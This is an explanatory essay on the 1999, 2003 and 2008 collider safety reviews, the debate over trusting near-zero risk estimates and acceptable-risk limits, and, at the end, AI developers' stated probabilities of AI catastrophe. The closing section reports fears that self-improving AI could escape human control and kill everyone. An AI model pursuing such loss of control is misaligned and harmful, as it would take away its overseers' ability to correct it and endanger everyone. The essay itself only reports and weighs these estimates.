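# Collider safety reviews, AI companies' risk estimates and the burden of proof

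## What the collider safety reviews of 1999, 2003 and 2008 argued

Physicists published safety reviews before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up in 2000 and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN started up in 2008. The reviews argued that the colliders could not destroy the Earth. Critics of AI companies now cite them as a precedent. They argue that physicists had to show a risk close to zero, while people who build advanced AI continue despite putting the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher.

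The burden of proof determines whether those who want to proceed or those who object have to make the case, and the standard of proof determines how strong that case has to be. A laboratory can accept the burden even if there is no agreed standard, so it matters which of the two the physicists met.

### Two machines and three feared events

RHIC collides gold nuclei head-on. At full energy, each proton or neutron in a nucleus carries 100 GeV (100 billion electronvolts). The LHC mostly collides protons, with a design energy of 7 TeV (7 trillion electronvolts) each, and collides lead nuclei for part of its running time. These energies are very small by everyday measures. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, likened a proton collision at the LHC to two mosquitoes colliding. The worry arose because that energy is concentrated in a minute volume.

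Vacuum decay is the most destructive of the three feared events. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in several states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough disturbance might push a tiny region into a more stable state. The new state would then spread at the speed of light and destroy the Earth and everything else in its path.

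A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, heavier relatives of the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. Whether it would be dangerous depends on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and remain harmlessly in the material where it landed. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a negative one would attract a positive nucleus, absorb it, become negative again, and attract the next. Once it had grown to about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. The process might continue until the whole planet had become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius, perhaps with an explosion like a supernova.

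The third fear concerns microscopic black holes. Under Einstein's general relativity, the LHC's collisions have far too little energy to make one. But in some theories space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong at very short distances, so the LHC could make one. Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once. If it were stable, it could settle inside the Earth, absorb the particles it ran into, and grow, very slowly at first, until it had consumed the planet.

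### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

The main argument against all three fears is that collisions of this kind already happen in nature. The argument is older than both machines. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traced it to a committee that met at Berkeley in January 1978 to consider whether an accelerator there might create super-dense matter that would grow by absorbing its surroundings. The committee answered that the Moon had survived billions of years of bombardment at similar energies. Its position paper was about a page long, and few physicists saw it.

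The argument starts with cosmic rays, which are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision at the LHC, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Ellis and colleagues calculated from the measured rate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The figure is about a billion for the Sun and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe.

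The last step calculates a limit on the risk from the number of collisions that have passed without disaster. If N comparable collisions have done so, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N, and a machine that makes n collisions runs a total risk of at most about n/N. The argument is that the true risk does not exceed this figure. The figure is an upper bound and not an estimate, because the true risk may be far lower or exactly zero.

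Vacuum decay suits this reasoning best, since a bubble of new vacuum would spread however fast the collision that made it was moving. Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked the case out in 1983. They counted about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. (Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that this step needs a correction, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative.)

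The Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions, but that might show only that fast strangelets and black holes are harmless, and any that a collider made might be slow. When two collider beams of equal energy meet head-on, their momentum cancels, so a new object may come out almost at rest. Anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon or the Earth keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break apart when it hit other nuclei, and a fast black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the planet.

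Dar and colleagues, theorists at CERN, closed the gap for strangelets by considering natural collisions like those in a collider. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space, and a strangelet made this way would be slow. Thin interstellar gas would stop it within a few million years, and it could then become part of a newly forming star. It would convert the star to strange matter, releasing energy that astronomers could hardly miss. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, the probability that a star like the Sun contains one is about 10¹⁶ × p. A typical galaxy has around 25 billion stars and about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets added even 50% to that rate of explosions, it would conflict with what astronomers know about supernovae, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

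At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", the time in which the bound would allow one dangerous strangelet.

### Brookhaven's review of 1999

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists for a single report on all the disaster scenarios. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They delivered the report in September 1999 and later published a revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. It concluded that the catastrophes were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and that there was no reason to delay the collider.

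The 1999 RHIC review argued first from theory. A strangelet disaster would require four things: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to matter, those lumps must carry negative charge, and a heavy-ion collision must be able to make them. The review described each as unlikely and the last as the least likely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, and physicists have compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. The review used a model fitted to earlier experiments, in which each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes it fifty times less likely to form. It put the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's whole life at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and described even this as a generous overestimate.

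The evidence from nature came second. For vacuum decay they repeated the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, which holds for iron nuclei. RHIC uses gold, and very heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, so the bound for gold on gold is weaker, 2 × 10⁻²⁶. For strangelets they turned to the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. How tight a bound the Moon gives depends on which natural collisions one accepts as similar enough to RHIC's:

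| Collisions on the Moon | Upper bound on a dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the same lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit at all) |

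The top row shows how the calculation works. About 10²⁸ iron collisions have taken place on the Moon at that energy. Dividing by a million to allow for strangelets that break up in the lunar soil leaves 10²² useful trials, and dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²² gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The reviewers took this bound "very seriously", because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energy and thought iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. If a reader rejects these judgements about physics and insists on RHIC's exact conditions, the lunar collisions provide no bound.

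Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the astronomical evidence. If collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the point of impact, the lunar bound no longer holds. If strangelets live longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star can form, the argument from exploding stars fails, although the lunar bound still holds. The astronomical evidence could not rule out a strangelet with both properties, so they conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They found such a combination contrived, and added that a loophole in the evidence does not make a disaster any more likely. Both points are fair, but they mean that the 1999 case against a strangelet disaster depended on trusting nuclear theory.

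### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

The 1999 review calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²², and called gravitational effects anywhere near the necessary strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The review assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC, then under construction, might produce black holes, by one calculation as often as once a second.

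CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up a panel of six, with one member from CERN and the others from Saclay, Paris, Aarhus, Oxford and Heidelberg. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), the panel accepted that the LHC might make black holes but argued that they would vanish at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass through this process and that the smallest lose it fastest. Physics World quoted the panel's overall finding as "no basis for any conceivable threat".

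Nobody had observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the effect, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that its reality for actual black holes "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, a safety case that relied on evaporation alone now looked weak.

In 2007 CERN's management formed the LHC Safety Assessment Group: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann of CERN, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Ellis and colleagues still argued that black holes would decay through Hawking radiation, and added a simpler argument that if two quarks can merge into a black hole, the same physics lets it break up into quarks again. They then considered what a black hole would do if these arguments were wrong and it was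 stable. An electrically charged one would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the survival of both rules out danger from charged black holes, but not from neutral ones.

For those they relied on a long paper that Mangano had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law-review article on the controversy, summarised its steps. If space and time have seven or more dimensions in total, a black hole trapped in the Earth would need billions of years to do harm. If they have five, it could take as little as about 300,000 years, which Giddings and Mangano thought too short to be reassuring. They therefore looked for bodies dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow the incoming cosmic rays too much for a clean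 comparison. White dwarfs, the compact remnants of ordinary stars, worked better, and Giddings and Mangano identified eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays had been making dangerous black holes, those eight stars would have disappeared long ago.

The safety argument about strangelets also grew stronger between the 2003 and 2008 reviews, because RHIC had by then run for years without finding any. The mix of particles it produced fitted a simple model that treats the collision as a very hot furnace. The same model described RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron. This supported the earlier assumption that collisions with iron on the Moon could stand in for gold collisions at RHIC. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons spread more thinly, so strangelets should be even harder to make there. Ellis and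 colleagues repeated the 2003 conclusion and said later developments had reinforced it.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected within weeks. He argued that black holes might behave differently from the model, or start out too small for white dwarfs to catch, and he proposed raising the LHC's energy in stages. Giddings and Mangano published a reply to his first point but, according to Johnson, left the point about size unanswered. CERN states in its public summary, *The safety of the LHC*, that Plaga's scenario is inconsistent and that the original paper had already covered black holes of that class.

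### What the physicists were required to show

No regulator told either laboratory how small the risk had to be, and neither laboratory had a limit of its own. Jaffe and colleagues declined to decide how much risk would be acceptable. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explained that American law leaves government agencies to judge the risk of their own experiments, although regulators often step in against private firms over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson also noted that one of the 1999 committee's risk models had first yielded a bound of 1 in 10,000, which the committee described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error"; the revised version has 1 in 100,000. The physicist Adrian Kent later argued for fixing an acceptable limit in advance.

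CERN also judged the safety of its own collisions. French and Swiss authorities reviewed the beam dump, the block that absorbs the spent beam, but no international agency sets rules for what collisions may create. The president of CERN's Council, where member states are represented, asked for a second opinion on the 2008 review. A panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, provided it in the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, which the full committee endorsed. The committee's members come from outside CERN, though they also advise the laboratory on its scientific programme.

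Public alarm had much to do with the timing of the reviews. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed readers' worries about black holes at RHIC with a reply from Wilczek, who dismissed that danger but raised a different one, strangelets. That July the *Sunday Times* reported, under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", that Marburger had already appointed his committee. By then the collider was complete. Cartlidge wrote in *Law and the end of the world* (2010) that Maiani set up the 2003 panel to prevent a similar reaction to the LHC.

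The authors' independence varied. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, doubted that the 1999 committee was disinterested, since its members had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta replied that the four had hardly worked together before and that physicists enjoy attacking one another's calculations. Five of the six authors in 2003 worked outside CERN. In 2008 only one of the five, Tkachev, did, and Johnson disputes even that because an early version of the report gave him a CERN affiliation. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested in 2000 that Brookhaven appoint two teams, one of them with the job of proving the experiments dangerous, but none of the three reviews used this arrangement.

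The courts did not set a standard either. Walter Wagner, one of the *Scientific American* letter-writers, sued over RHIC in California in May 1999, and the court found that it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. A New York court dismissed his second suit because the first was still running. A Swiss court dismissed a case against CERN because treaties give the organisation immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that American funding for the LHC did not bring it under the environmental law that Wagner and a fellow plaintiff had invoked, but she said the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". A German suit had also failed, and the plaintiffs had appealed. As of February 2010, Cartlidge reported, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

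Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote the 2009 and 2016 articles, argued that physicists kept presenting arguments as beyond doubt and quietly dropping them once someone found a weakness. By his account, they said first that colliders could not make black holes, then that the black holes would evaporate, and then that white dwarfs showed they were harmless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) said that CERN had "stopped relying on Hawking radiation". That overstates the change, since the 2008 review still uses evaporation as an argument and adds the astronomical evidence as a second argument for safety. But the confident 1999 statement about future colliders did fail within two years. Johnson also has a point about wording, since Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", while Ellis and colleagues, working from the same calculations,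 wrote of "no conceivable danger".

CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, answered that the analyses had gone through rigorous review, including peer review, and that the member states must endorse everything the laboratory does. Ellis complained that Johnson wrote like a television prosecutor. Ellis told Cartlidge that every new speculation leads back to the cosmic-ray argument, and said, "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews. They are a foregone conclusion". He added that the community nonetheless has a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its safety arguments are valid, thereby accepting that CERN bore the burden of proof.

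## How far a near-zero risk estimate can be trusted

The collider reviews produced very small risk estimates, such as at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year for strangelets at RHIC. These estimates hold only if the reasoning behind them is right, and careful physicists sometimes make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much the chance of such a mistake should add to a near-zero risk, using the LHC as their test case. Their paper, *Probing the Improbable*, appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

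### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose the authors of a report put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X stand for the catastrophe, and A for the statement that the report's argument is sound. The authors have calculated P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Anyone who has to decide whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. The laws of probability connect the two:

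P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬A) is the probability that it is unsound. P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

In the paper's example, the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. Adding the report's own estimate of one in a billion brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same holds when experts call a catastrophe impossible, because setting P(X|A) to zero leaves the formula's second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed.

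The correction matters only for very low estimates. If a report puts the risk at 10%, allowing for a flaw might change it to 10.001%. Doubt can also lower an estimate, as it would for one of 99.9%, but an estimate of one in a billion can get almost no lower.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguished errors of theory, model and calculation. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. A model applies the theory to one problem, and a calculation produces a number from the model. An argument is sound only if the theory and model are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct.

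Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of its theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the flow of heat out of the planet, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats rock from within. The yield estimate for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was wrong because of its model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

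Ord and colleagues used data from medicine to estimate how common such failures are. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, although lives were at stake. The researchers thought risk analysts would do better than that, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

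These rates transfer imperfectly to colliders. Ord and colleagues accepted that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and a safety review that many experts examine after a public alarm is not a typical paper. But journals retract only some of the papers that contain serious mistakes, and physicists who write about collider risk do make slips. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) criticised how others handled risk figures, but misstated one of those figures by a factor of two in the published version. He corrected it in 2015, after Eric Johnson queried the number. Like many errors, this one was harmless, as it did not affect his conclusions.

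### Applying the formula to colliders

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument that uses exploding stars to set a bound on the strangelet risk. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. That is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance of a disaster. But for the extra risk to stay below the bound, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

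Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already played devil's advocate and looked for weak steps in the argument. The argument assumes that a slow strangelet in space keeps growing as it absorbs hydrogen, until a forming star sweeps it up. Kent pointed out that absorbing hydrogen might instead make it harmless, while a strangelet made at RHIC would meet heavier nuclei and might still be dangerous. He also questioned whether positively charged strangelets are always safe, since one might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun if a spacecraft carried it there in reused detector parts. Kent did not think any of this likely. He wrote that scientists can ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right in everyday research, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake.

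Physicists overlooked another gap until RHIC had been running for five years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others are destroyed. Other planets and old stars provide fairer evidence against strangelets and black holes, because people would notice if those bodies had collapsed. They don't provide the same evidence against vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Survivors would see an intact sky even if it typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years.

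Tegmark and Bostrom tried to use the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often catastrophes could happen. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that natural catastrophes destroy or sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. According to the 1999 RHIC review, such disasters would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the upper bound for accelerators at 10⁻¹² a year.

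Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that Tegmark and Bostrom's argument contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve is the same whenever it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the date. The inference works only for a catastrophe that can ruin a region before any planets form there. That rules out strangelets and black holes but might include vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent's other objection, which does more damage to their figure, is that the ratio is 10, not 1,000, on the most cautious assumptions in the 1999 review. This would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Ord and colleagues described the original flaw as one that was found and fixed, and the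 dispute over the fix strengthens their case.

A further argument reduces the doubt if it could still hold when the others fail. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes for this reason. The argument from electric charge still applies if black holes do not evaporate, and the argument from white dwarfs still applies if black holes also lose their charge. But arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent noted that the astronomical bounds on strangelets also depend on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could weaken both the theoretical and the astronomical arguments.

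Ord and colleagues then asked what someone would have to believe to find the LHC's risk acceptable. Their illustration allows 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill). With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error, the chance of disaster when CERN's argument has failed must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

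Much depends on that judgement, which is open to challenge. The paper's own one-in-a-billion example used 0.1% for the same quantity, which would pass. Most flaws in a safety argument would not mean that the machine was dangerous, as Jaffe and colleagues had argued about the loopholes in the strangelet evidence. That is a good reason to choose a low number, but it does not show how low it should be.

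Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's safety report "should not be the final word". They argued that before the LHC could go ahead on the strength of that report alone, people from several disciplines would have to study the chance that its argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was, the acceptable number of expected deaths and the value of future generations. They did not claim to have found a mistake in CERN's physics, and they expected the LHC to run anyway. Some readers came away with a much more dramatic conclusion. In *Miscalculation Invalidates LHC Safety Assurances*, posted on the technology site Slashdot, KentuckyFC wrote that Oxford physicists had identified "a massive miscalculation".

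Ord went further in person, telling an Oxford conference in July 2008 that CERN should not switch on the LHC, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. A correction to the article gives his overall estimate of the chance of disaster as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. This is his personal probability and was not calculated in the paper. Taken at face value, it implies between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths.

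### Objections to the argument

CERN's Mangano was at the same conference and objected furiously. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said. Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival. Reason's correspondent, Ronald Bailey, asked Ord for another example of such an experiment, and Ord could not name one.

The paper answers a version of Mangano's complaint, that its argument might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but it requires a way to tell which dangers are plausible. Sandberg had seen this difficulty himself. *Three arguments against turning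 the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, argued that nobody may take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future good. Sandberg commented that this would rule out any large or new undertaking, including an attempt to cure a disease. He also worried that he could spend an evening inventing disasters and so add to the "known hazard" without learning anything. The colliders are an easier case than most, because physicists had found the proposed dangers plausible enough to analyse in detail.

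Ord and colleagues accepted that their own argument, too, might be wrong, and worked out the consequences. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take published estimates at face value, the report's estimate of one in a billion gets a weight of 90% and the revised estimate of one in a million gets 10%. The weighted average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

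A more serious difficulty is that not all the numbers are based on data. In *Unknown unknowns*, a *Physics World* column, Crease (2016) distinguished established probabilities, such as those of human mortality, which are based on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive or subjective" ones, which people derive from assumptions they cannot check. He wrote of the fictive kind that "it would be folly to use them as a guide to action". Crease was answering a poet, Peter Reynosa, who had warned that the LHC might destroy the world in some way nobody had thought of, but the distinction also applies to Ord's formula. The error rates in the formula are at least observed frequencies, although they come from other fields, but there are no data on the chance of disaster after an argument has failed.

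Crease is right about that, but leaving the term out amounts to setting it at zero, and there is no data for zero either. In Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord had asked only that CERN be honest about how much its figures depended on uncertain theory. He did not expect a precise probability. He also had a more specific reason for doubt than Reynosa. Physicists know that general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and they built the LHC because their understanding was incomplete. A physicist of the 1880s who trusted Newton would have seen no chance that an experiment could bend space and time.

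Bailey was unpersuaded because trillions of such experiments have already happened in nature. He cited Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of one in a trillion a year and called it a conservative estimate, but it is an upper bound, and Kent had already disputed the argument behind it.

### How small is small enough

An acceptable-risk limit is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a project may go ahead. With no such limit in place, Kent proposed a way of judging the published bounds. People who have only an upper bound to rely on should ask whether they would proceed if the true risk were equal to it. The main bound from exploding stars is 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years. Multiplied by six billion people, that gives 120 expected deaths. Kent was confident that RHIC would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The same multiplication gives very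 different results for the other strangelet bounds:

| Upper bound over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (the Moon, most favourable assumptions) | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ (exploding stars) | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ (stars, if the Earth's destruction is very slow) | 12,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ (the Moon, most cautious assumptions that yield a bound) | 60,000 |

Álvaro De Rújula, who had helped devise the argument from exploding stars, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. The result would be absurd as a forecast, but Kent used it to argue that the bound alone is not reassuring enough. In ordinary risk analysis, a small chance of losing many lives counts as at least as bad as losing the expected number for certain.

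The 1999 reviewers changed their paper after Kent criticised it. The first version called a bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable and described the result from exploding stars as 10⁸ times smaller than safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk 10⁸ times larger would probably destroy the Earth within five years. The revised version drops both claims and takes no position on acceptable risk. Kent later guessed that the confusion came from the argument about the Moon's survival. The Moon's survival would be next to impossible if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, but on the first version's most cautious assumptions, a 1 in 10,000 risk at RHIC is compatible with a 37% chance that the Moon survives. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised case. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

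Kent derived his own limits from British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaling that up to the world's population gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count too, and ten billion people live at any one time for another billion years, the loss is about 10¹⁷ lives and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledged that including future generations was controversial.

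People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He had more sympathy for the complaint that his limits ignored benefits, such as the lives that discoveries at RHIC might one day save. He wrote that benefits can justify taking a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the laboratories had argued that RHIC was safe, not that it was worth the danger.

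Under Ord's formula, Kent's limits are almost impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, keeping the total risk below 10⁻¹⁵ means that the chance of disaster if the argument fails must be below 10⁻¹¹. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a figure. Strictly applied, the limit would probably have stopped both colliders even if they were perfectly safe. Kent accepted that stricter rules might delay or prevent some experiments.

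An acceptable-risk limit far above Kent's comes from the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air or the oceans. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory. By her account, Compton would have stopped if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, but it was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that this limit equates to about 7,000 expected deaths among the people alive in 1945.

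Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe's two explanations for the figure are hard to reconcile. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thought Compton probably did state the figure, since he apparently never corrected Buck's article. If Compton did, the figure shows what risk he was willing to accept, but not that anyone had calculated the risk.

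The physicists who studied the problem at Los Alamos concluded that a burning patch of air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, so the fire could not spread. In their report, written after the Trinity test of July 1945, they were less certain than Bethe. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and recommended further work.

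## What AI developers have said about the risk, and how much weight the numbers bear

Collider physicists argued over risks of 1 in 10,000 or less. Several AI developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, and their staff) put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The developers' figures come from interviews and social media posts, not from safety reviews.

### The warnings of September 2026

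On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on the stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In his post, reproduced by Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Coxon feared that AI would soon start to improve itself, and wrote that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

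Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The British radio station Gaydio quoted another part of his post, in which he said that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how such systems might wipe people out.

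Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

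### What each developer said

Hubinger's figure was not unusual. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a higher one a year earlier at a conference in Washington, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that he said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for anything in between, so he can hardly have meant them to be precise. He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that the risk of things going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%".

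Elon Musk said in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). At the time, he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI.

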